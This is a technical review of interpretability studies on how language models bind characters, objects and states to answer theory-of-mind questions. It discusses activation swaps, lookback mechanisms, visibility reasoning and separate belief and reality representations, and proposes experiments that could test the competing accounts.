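In nearly every case, the swap made the model answer "beer" when done between layers 34 and 52, and "tea" when done after layer 56. Prakash and colleagues conclude that in the earlier layers the last token holds a reference to the drink, which the model uses to fetch the word between layers 52 and 56.

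"Beer" is a surprising answer because neither run would have produced it alone. The model would have answered "coffee" if the swap had had no effect, and "tea" if the swap had simply carried over the second run's answer. The second story doesn't mention beer, so the copied vector must contain information that the model combines with the original story to pick out beer, rather than the word itself.

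The swap produces "beer" almost every time, and "tea" a few layers later. This pattern would be strange if the swap merely disturbed the model and made it fall back on the only other drink in the story. A disturbance would more likely produce a mixture of "beer", "coffee" and "unknown".

The researchers first replaced the whole vector, which avoids the illusion that Makelov and colleagues found, so the effect does not depend on a lucky choice of subspace. They then looked for a smaller part of the vector that would work by training a mask on 80 pairs and checking it on another 80. Of the 8,192 dimensions, 20 were enough for the reference and 33 for the word. In the first preprint, Prakash and colleagues reported 9 and 30 dimensions for the same experiment, so the exact sizes probably depend on details of the search.

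The researchers also looked for attention heads that could read the reference. For each head $i$, they projected its query weights onto the subspace and measured the size of the result,

$$\text{score}_i = \lVert \tilde{Q}^{(i)} S \rVert_F ,$$

where $\tilde{Q}^{(i)}$ contains the head's normalised query weights, the columns of $S$ are the directions of the subspace, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The heads with high scores were in later layers, as expected. So were the heads whose value weights aligned with the subspace for the word. A high score means that a head is able to read from the subspace, not that it does so on these stories.

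The swap gives less clear evidence of what the reference refers to. In the second story, tea is the first state, but Carla is also the first character and the cup is the first object. The vector could contain "state 1", as the account requires, or it could still contain "character 1, object 1". Either would lead the model to beer. The reference could even be the drink's position in the text, because the template puts the first drink in nearly the same place every time. Earlier experiments by Feng and Steinhardt and by Dai and colleagues give some reason to doubt that models rely on position, but those experiments used other models and texts.

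### Swaps at the drinks

If the vectors at the drink words contain addresses, swapping those addresses should make the model retrieve the wrong drink. To test this, the researchers used a second story with the same characters, objects and drinks, but with the two sentences in reverse order. The model answered "coffee" to the question about Carla and the cup in both runs. The researchers replaced the vector at "beer" in the original run with the vector at "beer" from the second run, where beer came second. They did the same for "coffee", which came first in the second run.

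Each word stayed where it was, but "beer" now carried information marking it as the second drink, and "coffee" carried information marking it as the first. The question still referred to the second character and the second object, so the account predicts "beer". The model gave this answer most reliably when the swap took place between layers 33 and 38. In much earlier layers, the vectors at the drinks encode little more than the words themselves, so swapping them makes no difference.

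The first preprint reports that a 14-dimensional subspace was enough. This is good evidence that the token for each drink contains something besides the word itself that connects it to Carla and the cup. Because the swap exchanges everything about the order at once, it does not show what form the connection takes.

It is also odd that the effect is strongest only up to layer 38. After the swap, "beer" carries the ordering ID "state 2". The last token is supposed to have fetched "state 2" by layer 38 and to use it to find the word only at layers 52 to 56. A swap at layer 45, for example, should therefore still lead the last token to "beer".

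The answer lookback may rely partly on where a token is in the text. Llama models add position information inside the attention heads, so a vector moved to another token doesn't carry its original position with it. This would explain why late swaps have less effect, but it would also mean that the reference at the last token is not purely an ordering ID.

### Swaps at the characters and objects

The account also requires that the ordering IDs start at the characters and objects and reach both the address and the pointer from there. The researchers tested this with the two stories in the table above. They gave Carla, the cup, Bob and the bottle their vectors from the second story, where Carla and the cup come first and Bob and the bottle come second.

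If the model can recompute everything that depends on these vectors, its answer should not change. The pointer and the address at "coffee" both become "character 1, object 1", so they still match. But if the researchers hold the vectors at the drinks fixed, "coffee" keeps its old address and the new pointer matches "beer" instead.

When the drinks were held fixed, swaps between layers 20 and 34 made the model answer "beer", as predicted. When the drinks were not held fixed, the model still answered "coffee". The second result alone would mean little, because a swap that had no effect would also leave the answer as "coffee". Together, the results show that the same information affects both the drink and the question, which is the main difference between a lookback and a simple transfer from one token to the next.

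The table brings together the layers at which Llama-3-70B-Instruct behaved as the account predicts.

| Tokens swapped | What they hold, according to the account | Layers | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects, with drinks held fixed | their ordering IDs | 20–34 | beer |
| Drinks | address and the drink's ordering ID | 33–38 | beer |
| Last token | the ordering ID of the right drink | 34–52 | beer |
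| Last token | the word for the drink | after 56 | tea in place of coffee |

### Swapping the character and the object separately

In all the swaps so far, the character and the object changed together or not at all. A model could also answer the question about Carla and the cup from "Carla" alone, because she fills only one container. A program that ignored the object would have predicted "beer" in the same three experiments.

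In another set of swaps, described in the appendices, Prakash and colleagues changed the IDs one at a time. In the original story, Carla fills a cup with tea and then Bob fills a bottle with water. The questions paired one character with the other's container, so the model answered "unknown" before any swap. The table gives the ordering IDs of the character and the object in the question.

| ID changed | Question | IDs before | IDs after | Predicted answer |
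|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character, in the story | Carla, bottle | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | water |
| Object, in the story | Carla, bottle | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | tea |
| Character, in the question | Carla, bottle | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | water |
| Object, in the question | Bob, cup | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | water |

For the swaps in the story, the researchers held the vectors at the drinks fixed. They could not easily change the object's ID alone, so they swapped the IDs of both the characters and the objects and left the character's ID in the question unchanged.

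The changes had the predicted effects. When Carla became the second character, the model answered as if she had filled the bottle. When the bottle became the first object instead, the model gave the drink that Carla had poured into the cup. The subspaces for the question had at most 5 dimensions for the character and 7 for the object in the first preprint, compared with up to 29 and 58 for the same roles in the story.

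These results rule out the program that ignores the object. They also show that the model represents the two IDs separately at the question, since the researchers could change one without changing the other. Whether the model answers "unknown" depends on how the two IDs combine.

### Other models and three triples

The researchers repeated the main swaps on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, with 80 pairs for each experiment, and found the same pattern. The separate swaps of characters and objects also replicated. The researchers lacked the computing power to look for subspaces, so they replaced only whole vectors. The replications therefore support the order of the steps, but not the claim that the IDs take up only a small part of the vector. The similar steps in Qwen are still significant because it comes from a different family and has a fifth as many parameters as the original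 model.

The researchers also tested stories with three characters, three objects and three states. All three strong models could answer the questions when the story had no visibility sentences, but none could do so consistently when it had them. The researchers ran the swaps only on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using stories without visibility sentences, and report that it used the same two lookbacks.

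The shorter stories have only two drinks, so a swap that turns the model away from the right drink leaves only one other. The third triple removes this weakness. The model now has to find a particular one of the two remaining drinks, so a reference such as "the other drink" is no longer enough.

The longer story also has more questions whose answer is "unknown". Each of the three characters knows about one container, so three of the nine possible questions have a drink as the answer and the other six have "unknown". However, the character's number still always equals the object's, because the addresses are "1, 1", "2, 2" and "3, 3".

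*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that retrieval by position works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. A story with two triples has no middle item, and even three triples make a short list.

### One index or two

Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model binds each character, object and state by storing their IDs at the state's token. The swaps at the drink tokens support part of this, since they show that some information at "coffee" connects it to the right question. But the templates make it hard to tell whether that information is an address with two IDs.

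The first character always uses the first object, and the second character always uses the second object. The address at "beer" is "1, 1" and the one at "coffee" is "2, 2", so the second number in each address repeats the first. The model could instead store an event index, a single number for each sentence, with 1 for everything in the first sentence and 2 for everything in the second. An event index would also let the model answer correctly on the crossed story, but in a different way from a two-index address.

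With one number per sentence, the model could use a simple rule to answer all four questions. If the character and the object in the question have the same number, it returns the drink with that number. If their numbers differ, it answers "unknown". The model has to keep the character's number and the object's number separate at the question, but each drink needs only one number.

This rule predicts the same answers as the published algorithm in every swap described above. In the second story, tea belongs to sentence 1, so copying the reference at the last token leads to beer. Exchanging the numbers at the drinks also leads to beer, as does moving Carla and the cup to sentence 1 while the drinks stay fixed. If the drinks don't stay fixed, that move leaves the answer unchanged, as long as each drink takes its number from the character or the object before it. In the separate swaps, giving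 Carla the number 2 makes her match the bottle, and the model answers "water".

The program that stores only pairs is also consistent with these results. It looks up the drink for the character and the drink for the object, then compares them. Both lookups return water when Carla becomes the second character, and both return tea when the bottle becomes the first object. Crossed stories would distinguish this program from the triple program, but CausalToM has none, so the high IIA in these experiments is not evidence for stored triples over stored pairs.

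A different swap in the same stories could at least distinguish one index from two. Suppose the researchers exchanged only the character's part of the address between the two drinks in the original story, so that "beer" had the address "character 2, object 1". If the addresses contain two separate IDs, the model should now answer "beer" to the question about Carla and the bottle, which it normally answers with "unknown". If each drink has only a single number, there would be no separate part to exchange, and Carla and the bottle would still have different numbers, so the model should still answer "unknown".

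A story could also break the link between the two numbers, for instance by mentioning the bottle and the cup in one order and having the characters use them in the reverse order. The first character would then use the second object, and the address at the first drink would be "1, 2". A model that stored only the number of the sentence would probably not distinguish this address from "1, 1".

### How the model arrives at "unknown"

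Using one index instead of two changes a model's answers only when the correct answer is "unknown". In those questions, the character and the object have different indices, so a model that used just one index would answer incorrectly.

The algorithm published by Prakash and colleagues does not cover questions that pair a character with the other character's object. Their pseudocode compares the pointer with the address of the first drink, then with that of the second, and fetches the ordering ID of the drink that matches. It has no instruction for when neither matches. For Carla and the bottle, the pointer is "2, 1" and the addresses are "1, 1" and "2, 2", so the program ends without an answer. The pseudocode also has no entry for a character who isn't in the story, such as Bob in the story about David and Carla.

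One more line would make the program return "unknown" when nothing matches. It is less obvious how a transformer would do this, because the weights of an attention head always add up to one. If each matching ID adds 1 to the score, "beer" and "coffee" both score 1 for the question about Carla and the bottle, so a head that attended only to the two drinks would take half of its information from each.

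The model would then have to treat such a mixture as a sign that there is no answer. Alternatively, its attention heads might attend to some other token when neither drink matches fully, or the model might compare the character's number with the object's before it attends to the drinks. The last option is the simple rule for a single index per sentence.

The swaps don't distinguish these possibilities. The researchers left questions with the answer "unknown" out of the main experiments on the two lookbacks. The separate swaps start from "unknown", but each creates a match and the predicted answer is always a drink, so they show only that a match is enough to make the model stop answering "unknown". Starting with a question whose answer is a drink and making the two numbers differ would test whether a mismatch is enough to produce "unknown". For example, in a question about Carla and the cup,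 giving Carla the first character's ID should change the answer from "coffee" to "unknown".

### Ignorance without false belief

No object in CausalToM has two states, so the model never has to give a belief that differs from reality. It would give the same four answers if it treated "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" as "What did Bob put in the bottle?" and answered "unknown" when he put nothing in it.

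In their conclusion, Prakash and colleagues write that they have mapped how the model processes both partial knowledge and false beliefs. The stories without visibility sentences provide evidence only for partial knowledge. The researchers also ran some swaps on false-belief stories from BigToM, but describe those results as preliminary.

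## How models update beliefs when one character sees the other

Three of the CausalToM templates end with sentences about who can see whom. In one, the story of Bob's beer and Carla's coffee continues: "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Under the prompt's rules, a character can form a belief by observing an action, so Bob now believes that the cup contains coffee, although he never touched it.

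| Question | IDs in the question | Neither sees the other | Bob sees Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, bottle | 1, 1 | beer | beer |
| Bob, cup | 1, 2 | unknown | coffee |
| Carla, cup | 2, 2 | coffee | coffee |
| Carla, bottle | 2, 1 | unknown | unknown |

Only the answer about Bob and the cup changes. That question combines a character from one clause of the story with an object from another, so its pointer is "character 1, object 2". This pointer matches the address at "beer" ("1, 1") only on the character and the address at "coffee" ("2, 2") only on the object.

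The visibility sentences come after both drinks, so the model can't add Bob to the address at "coffee". The information that Bob knows about the coffee must therefore be at those sentences or later.

Almost all the models that Prakash and colleagues tested scored lower on these stories, possibly because they struggle to infer beliefs from what characters perceive. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024), an earlier study of eight models, found this difficulty, although the models were reasonably good at inferring what characters perceive. CausalToM states outright who can see whom, so it mainly tests the inference from perception to belief.

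### The visibility lookback

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a third lookback when one character can see the other. For a question about Bob and the cup, it works as follows.

When the model processes "Bob can observe Carla's actions", it forms a visibility ID at that sentence's tokens. The ID encodes the relation between the ordering IDs of the observer and the observed character, roughly "character 1 sees character 2". One copy stays at the sentence as an address, and another goes to later tokens, including the question's, as a pointer. Attention heads at these later tokens match the pointer with the address and fetch a payload from the visibility sentence. The payload contains some information about Carla that the model can use to answer a question about Bob.

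Conference slides by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, show the visibility lookback feeding into the binding lookback, which then retrieves the drink. Steele and colleagues later adopted this account and describe beliefs based on sight as arriving by "a visibility-gated lookback".

### Three swaps

The first preprint gives this example of the stories used to test the account. Carla acts first and may or may not see Bob, who can't see her in either story.

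| | First sentence | Second sentence | Carla sees Bob | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Carla, cup, beer | Bob, bottle, coffee | no | Carla, bottle | unknown |
| Second story | Carla, cup, tea | Bob, bottle, water | yes | Carla, bottle | water |

The researchers copied vectors from the second run into the original run. If these vectors contain only the information that Carla sees Bob, the model should combine it with the original story and answer "coffee", which neither run produces on its own. If the vectors contain the word for the drink, the model should answer "water".

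Prakash and colleagues made three versions of the swap in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, replacing the vectors at the visibility sentences, those at the question and answer tokens, or both. The table shows when the model answered "coffee".

| Layer of the swap | Visibility sentences alone | Question and answer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–23 | yes | no | yes |
| 24–31 | no | no | yes |
| after 31 | no | yes | yes |

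The middle row is the evidence for a lookback. If the model instead copied the information from the visibility sentence to the question in a single step, for example at layer 27, a swap at the sentence would work up to that layer and a swap at the question would work from then on, so one of the two would always work.

If the model uses a lookback, there should be a range of layers where a swap at the sentence or the question alone fails, because the lookback needs two matching copies of the ID. Before layer 24, a swap at the sentence changes the source of both copies, so they still match. Between layers 24 and 31, the pointer has reached the question but the payload hasn't. A swap at the sentence alone then leaves the old pointer in place, and a swap at the question alone leaves the old address, so the copies don't match. Swapping at both places restores the match. After layer 31, the payload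 itself is at the question, so a swap there is enough.

The same three swaps gave a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

### Other explanations for the gap

The gap rules out a transfer in one step, but a gradual transfer could produce the same pattern without any pointer or address. Suppose several attention heads each pass on part of the information between layers 24 and 31, and half of it has arrived by layer 27. At that layer, a swap at the sentence would change only the half still to come, and a swap at the question would change only the half already there. If the model needs more than half to conclude that Carla knows about the bottle, neither swap would work alone, but the two would work together.

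The success of the joint swap does little to show how the model uses information about who sees whom. The swap replaces the visibility sentences and the question and answer after them, leaving only the instructions and the story from the original run. Those earlier tokens can't contain information about who sees whom, so the swap should work under almost any account in which the model uses that information.

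Further experiments could test whether heads at the question attend to the visibility sentence only when the two copies of the ID match. They could also isolate a subspace for the ID and change only the address or only the pointer, because the three swaps replaced whole vectors, which contain much other information.

It is unclear why swapping vectors at the visibility sentences has an effect only from layer 10. A swap before any layer has run would amount to changing "cannot" to "can" in the text, which should work. Different names might explain the later start. In the slides' example, the original story has Karen and Max, while the story the vectors are copied from has Carla and Bob. In the first layers, the copied vectors would still refer to Carla and Bob, who don't appear in the original story. In later layers, they might refer to the first and second character, which would apply to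 any pair of names. But the preprint reports the same starting layer with an example in which both stories use the same names, so this explanation is uncertain.

Prakash and colleagues describe the joint swap as stable from layer 10 onwards. But they also report that after layer 56 the last token holds the word for the drink, which is "water" in the second run. A swap that includes the last token after that layer should therefore produce "water", not "coffee". Presumably, either the stable range ends before that point or the swap leaves out the last token.

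### What the payload might be

Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what the payload contains. They speculate that it is the ordering ID of the observed character, which would be Carla's in the story where Bob sees her.

Their evidence comes from attention knockout, which stops the heads at some tokens from attending to others. If the model then fails, the blocked tokens probably supplied something it needed. The researchers applied this to the second visibility sentence, which in the example pair says whether Carla sees Bob. They blocked it from attending to the second story sentence (where Bob fills the bottle), the first visibility sentence, or both. They first blocked all heads at all layers, then restored attention one layer at a time and measured IIA.

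All three blocks lowered IIA. The researchers attribute the drop up to layer 15 to the characters' ordering IDs, which the second visibility sentence has to fetch because it names both characters. But IIA remained low after layer 15, especially when they blocked both sentences. They conclude that the second visibility sentence fetches something else that the payload needs.

This is weak evidence that the payload is a character's ID. The knockout shows that the information comes from Bob's story sentence, but that sentence also contains the bottle and the coffee, so the information could be about either of those instead. The timing slightly favors this alternative, because if the visibility sentence has both characters' IDs by layer 15, the information it still has to receive after that may well be something different, such as a reference to the drink.

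It is also unclear why the first visibility sentence matters. It only says that Bob cannot observe Carla, so it contains no direct information about the bottle. The model may use this sentence to carry forward information from the story, or it may compare the two visibility sentences to work out who sees whom.

A graded measure would help separate small effects from large ones. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) blocks attention in a similar way in two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, and measures how far the log-probability of the model's original answer falls. It counts a fall as critical if it exceeds 1 nat, the point at which the answer is about 2.7 times less likely. It studies nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another believes, and does not test the visibility lookback.

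### Substituting one character for another

If the guess about the payload is right, the model may not need to store a new triple for Bob, the cup and coffee. It could put Carla's ID in place of Bob's and run the binding lookback as usual:

$$(1, 2) \;\longrightarrow\; (2, 2) \;\longrightarrow\; s = 2 \;\longrightarrow\; \text{"coffee"}.$$

The model would then answer a question about Bob's belief by looking up what Carla did. This is an inference from the proposed mechanism, and none of the experiments tests it directly.

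If the model always replaced Bob's ID with Carla's, it could not answer the question about Bob and his own bottle, because "1, 1" would become "2, 1", which matches nothing. Adding Carla's ID to the pointer while keeping Bob's would avoid this. If each matching ID adds 1 to the score, "coffee" scores 2 and "beer" scores 1 for the question about Bob and the cup. The scores are reversed for Bob and the bottle.

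In both cases, though, each drink gets one point from a character, so only the object determines which drink scores highest. This suggests an even simpler method, in which the payload could be a flag meaning "this character has seen everything" and the model could then ignore the character and look up the object. The flag would be enough because, in a story with two characters, a character who sees the other knows everything that happens.

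A third possibility is that the model stores a new triple at the visibility sentence instead of at "coffee". The table compares the three possibilities for the question about Bob and the cup.

| Payload | How the model finds "coffee" | New triple for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Carla's ordering ID | Adds it to the pointer and matches the address "2, 2" | no |
| A flag that Bob has seen everything | Ignores Bob and looks up object 2 | no |
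| The drink's ordering ID, stored with Bob and the cup | Goes straight to the second drink | yes |

All three explanations predict the results of the swaps. The knockout result counts somewhat against the flag, because a model processing the visibility sentence should not need information about the bottle to record that Carla can see Bob. The result fits a stored triple at least as well as it fits the ID of the observed character.

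The difference between substitution and stored beliefs matters for whether models store triples at all. Substitution needs only one triple per action, however many people watch, while storing beliefs takes more triples with every observer. A model that uses a flag doesn't need the character's part of the address to answer these questions, so they would reveal little about how it binds three roles.

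### Three characters

Adding a third character would distinguish the flag from the other two possibilities. Suppose Bob sees Carla but not David, and David fills a jar with tea. When asked what Bob believes the jar contains, a model that treated Bob as having seen everything would answer "tea" instead of "unknown".

Substitution would also be harder with three characters. If Bob sees Carla and Carla sees David, the model should use Carla's ID to find what Bob knows about the cup, but it should not then substitute David for Carla. There are also six possible relations of the form "X sees Y" among three characters, compared with two between two characters.

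None of the three strong models consistently solved three-triple stories with visibility sentences, so Prakash and colleagues did not run the swaps on them. How these models use visibility information in longer stories is therefore unknown, even for cases they answer correctly.

The models may have failed because they rely on something like the flag, which works only when one observer sees everything. But longer prompts with more sentences about who cannot see whom may also be hard for other reasons. Prakash and colleagues do not report the models' wrong answers, which might have helped distinguish these explanations. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

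### BigToM

BigToM includes stories about false beliefs, which CausalToM lacks. A language model wrote these stories by filling in causal templates, as *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) describes. When 200 people rated test items, they gave BigToM's items higher ratings than items from two other sources, one of them written by experts.

In the forward-belief questions, a model has to infer what a character believes from what the character perceives of an event. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found a clear gap in accuracy between the true-belief and false-belief conditions for Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat.

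Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their swaps on BigToM with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, as a preliminary test.

| Tokens swapped | CausalToM layers | BigToM layers |
|---|---|---|
| Character in the question | similar to BigToM | 9–28 |
| Last token, reference to the state | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Last token, word for the state | after 56 | after 59 |
| Visibility sentence alone | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Question alone | after 31 | after 26 |
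| Visibility sentence and question | from 10 | all |

For the first row, the researchers paired a story with a question from another story, about a character who was missing from the first, so the model answered "unknown". They then copied in that character's vector from a run where the character did appear, and the model answered with a state. This suggests that the vector contained a reference that the model could also apply to the story it was copied into.

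The swaps at the last token used two unrelated stories. The answer was the first state mentioned in one story, "thrilling plot", and the second state mentioned in the other, "almond milk". Copying the last token's vector from the first story into the second made the model answer "oat milk", the first state in the second story. Two unrelated stories are unlikely to mention their first state at the same token, so the reference is more likely to be to the state's order of mention than to its position in the text. The restaurant stories could not distinguish between the two.

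To test visibility, the researchers paired true-belief samples with false-belief ones. The swap should make the model answer with the other state in the original story, which is wrong for that character. Again, from about layer 18 to layer 26, neither swap worked alone, but the two together did.

This is the main evidence in the study that visibility information controls an answer about a false belief, but it does not support the guess about the payload. In the restaurant, seeing an action gives a character a belief where there was none, whereas in BigToM, seeing an event replaces an old belief with a new one. The payload in BigToM therefore has to help the model choose between two states. The ID of an observed character would not obviously do that, and some events, such as a flood, may have no observed character. A simple record of whether the character saw the event would be enough.

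### What "the same mechanism" means

Prakash and colleagues also found that the subspace directions encoding the reference at the last token differ significantly between BigToM and CausalToM. They leave explaining this difference to future work.

The similarity therefore covers the order of the steps and the kind of information at each token, but not exactly how the vector encodes that information. A researcher who found the directions that encode the reference in the restaurant stories could not assume that those directions would show which state the model is about to retrieve in another text.

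The result is a little surprising, because when Feng and Steinhardt moved binding vectors from texts about food or shapes to texts about countries, the vectors kept much of their effect. But their texts were all short lists of pairs, and may have been more alike than a restaurant template and a set of varied stories.

Part of the difference may also come from the search for subspaces. Stored vectors from different datasets vary in different ways, so the search may start from different directions even if the model uses the same code in each. The search also favours small subspaces. If the model encodes the reference redundantly, the search could select one part of the code in the restaurant stories and another in BigToM.

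If the difference is real, it has at least two possible explanations. The model may use separate sets of attention heads for the two kinds of story, with both sets carrying out the same steps. Or the same heads may read both subspaces, since a head's query matrix can respond to many directions at once.

Copying a vector between datasets would help test whether the references are interchangeable. The researchers could take the last token's vector, at layer 45 for example, from a BigToM story whose answer is the second state and copy it into a restaurant story whose answer is the first drink. If the model then answered with the second drink, the later layers could use a reference from either kind of story, even though the search found the references in different directions for each.

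## One object in two states, believed and real

The restaurant stories contain no false beliefs. In a preprint from July 2026, Steele and colleagues study false beliefs with stories in which a character is wrong about the colour of a cup. If Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, the model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". They propose that one part of the model's internal state, the value slot, holds a colour, and that another part, the router, determines whether the model reports the believed colour or the real one.

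### Earlier probes for belief

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* had already looked for beliefs inside language models. The researchers gave Mistral-7B-Instruct BigToM stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The researchers then trained two probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the output of each attention head at the last token. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and the other whether it was true from Noor's point of view.

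Many heads contained enough information to tell whether the statement was true. For whether it was true from Noor's point of view, most heads were no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers reached more than 80% accuracy. Those heads must contain information beyond whether the statement is actually true, because Noor's view matches the facts in only half of the cases.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers shifted the outputs of the best heads in the direction that the probes associated with a character believing a false statement. Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on false-belief questions and fell from 95% to 85% on true-belief questions. Shifting the outputs in random directions made almost no difference. DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat's accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. It answered both questions correctly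 for 38% of stories, up from 37%, so the shift mostly made it more likely to treat characters as mistaken.

These probes classify each statement as a whole. They don't show where the model stores the kind of milk or what connects it to Noor and the pitcher.

### Four kinds of story

Steele and colleagues use four kinds of short story, and the answer is always a colour.

| Kind | Story | Completion | Answer |
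|---|---|---|---|
| Selective visibility | Anna paints the cup blue, and Ben paints it red. Carol sees only Anna. | Carol thinks the cup is | blue |
| Asserted belief | Anna believes the cup is blue. | Anna thinks the cup is | blue |
| Belief against reality | Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red. | Anna thinks the cup is / In fact the cup is | blue / red |
| Second-order belief | Ben thinks the cup is blue, but Anna knows it is red. | Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is | blue |

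A character's belief can be asserted, meaning the text states it outright, or derived, meaning the model has to infer it from what the character saw, as in the story about Carol.

A model could answer many such questions correctly without tracking beliefs, for example by repeating the last colour in the text (recency). The researchers therefore put the sentences in random order and measure the difference in accuracy between the two orders, which they call the order gap. A model that always repeats the last colour gets every question right in one order and wrong in the other, so its overall accuracy is 50% and its order gap is 100 percentage points.

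Another shortcut is to copy the only colour in the text. To prevent this, the stories about derived and false beliefs contain two colours. A model with 3 billion parameters (3B) answered 94% of second-order questions correctly when the text contained one colour, but only 28% when it contained two. It scored below the 50% expected from random guessing between the two colours because it tended to give the real one. The asserted-belief stories still contain only one colour, so a model can answer questions about them by copying.

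Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, often failed the questions about reality because they repeated the state mentioned most recently. The researchers added worked examples to these models' prompts. The examples use different verbs and sentence patterns from the test stories, so the models can't learn from them which clause to copy.

### The boundary between 3B and 7B

Three models of about 3B parameters failed the selective-visibility task, and three of about 7B solved it in either order. Qwen2.5-3B reached 87%, but with a gap of 28 points between the two orders. Pythia-2.8b relied entirely on recency, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5, which the researchers could test only through their answers, made no mistakes.

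This boundary depends partly on the prompt. With four worked examples, a 3B model also reached 87% on selective visibility, this time in either order. On belief against reality, the examples raised the 7B base model to 95% but led the 3B model to answer according to the order of the sentences. The 3B model could apparently infer a belief from what a character saw, but could not keep that belief separate from a conflicting fact. The researchers therefore made their swaps in 7B and 14B models.

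### The value slot

The swaps use distributed alignment search to find a subspace that controls the colour in the answer. Once they have trained a subspace on one kind of question, the researchers apply it to another kind. If $E_{A \to B}$ is the effect on question type $B$ of a subspace trained on type $A$, and $E_{\text{random}}$ is the effect of a random subspace, they measure transfer as

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{E_{A \to B} - E_{\text{random}}}{E_{A \to A} - E_{\text{random}}}.$$

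A value of 1 means the subspace works as well on the new questions as on its own questions, and 0 means it works no better than a random subspace.

In the base models, transfer between asserted and derived beliefs was between 0.74 and 0.97. The subspaces for the two kinds of belief each had eight dimensions and shared about three. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer was 0.47 from asserted to derived beliefs and 0.89 in the other direction. Steele and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning enlarged a part of the representation that is used only for derived beliefs. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, transfer was similar in both directions, so instruction tuning does not always produce this difference.

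The two kinds of belief also respond differently to changes in the text. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B did so about as often. Adding a sentence about who saw what almost never changed answers about an asserted belief. The first result confirms that the models use what Carol saw, but any model that solves the task must do so. Steele and colleagues attribute this step to the visibility lookback but have not located it inside their models.

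A subspace trained on questions about Anna's belief had 89–95% as much effect on questions about the real colour. Transfer was also high in the other direction, and it was 0.94 in a test with materials instead of colours. Steele and colleagues call this subspace the value slot. It holds "blue" or "red" but does not mark the colour as believed or real.

That information is still present at the same token. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe distinguished the colour word in the belief sentence from the one in the reality sentence with perfect accuracy in layers 1 to 28. The swap result shows only that this information lies outside the slot. The information could serve as the address in a lookback, since an address has to distinguish the two colour words.

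The result also makes the transfer between asserted and derived beliefs less striking. If the slot just holds a colour, the model would use it for both kinds of belief because both lead to a colour as the answer, even if they shared nothing specific to belief. Feng and Steinhardt's formula already separates the content of an attribute from the ID that binds it, so a slot with no information about belief or reality fits the earlier accounts of binding.

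The preprint is inconsistent about where the slot is. Its method description places the swap at the token where the model answers, but other passages place the slot at the token for the value, which is the colour word in the story. A slot at the answer token would resemble the word that the answer lookback fetches, while a slot at the colour word would resemble the payload stored there. In either case, a colour should transfer between belief and reality.

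### The router

If the slot doesn't distinguish belief from reality, something else must. To find it, the researchers trained a subspace at the last token of the question, then copied this subspace from a text about a different object and colour. Suppose that text says someone believes a bowl is green. The researchers copy the subspace into the incomplete sentence "The cup is", which models usually complete with the real colour, red. If the subspace contains a colour, the model should answer "green". If it contains an instruction to report a belief, the model should answer "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be.

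The models always gave the cup's own believed colour, not the colour from the other text. In the reverse swap, a subspace copied from a text about reality made the models report the cup's real colour. These results held in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models, on stories that the researchers had not used to find the subspaces. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on sentences with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced".

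The researchers found separate routers for belief and reality. When they used either router for the other's job, it had at most 28% of its usual effect, just under the 30% limit they had set before testing the Mistral and OLMo-2 models. The routers' subspaces are also nearly at right angles to each other.

The researchers then removed each router during ordinary runs. The table gives accuracy before and after.

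| Model | Belief questions, belief router removed | Reality questions, reality router removed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 95.6% → 0% | 100% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

Removing the other router or a random eight-dimensional subspace had little effect. This is good evidence that the models rely on these directions when nobody intervenes.

After the removal, the models tended to give the other colour, so they answered questions about reality with the believed colour. This is puzzling because the same models usually give the real colour when the question doesn't indicate a point of view. If reality were the default, removing the reality router should have left answers about reality unchanged. Setting part of a vector to zero may not have the same effect as asking a neutral question.

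### Checks on the router

The belief router failed one of the researchers' checks in the Qwen models. Copying it into a question that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some of the answers. Steele and colleagues think this happened because the copied vectors differ slightly from those Qwen normally produces for such questions. In Mistral-7B, the check was uninformative because a random subspace disrupted the answers almost as much as the router did.

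Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe an illusion related to the one Makelov and colleagues found. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but does not affect the output. A separate direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping "man" to "woman" in a subspace halfway between the two would change "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the number of the verb. They also found such features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using distributed alignment search with linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

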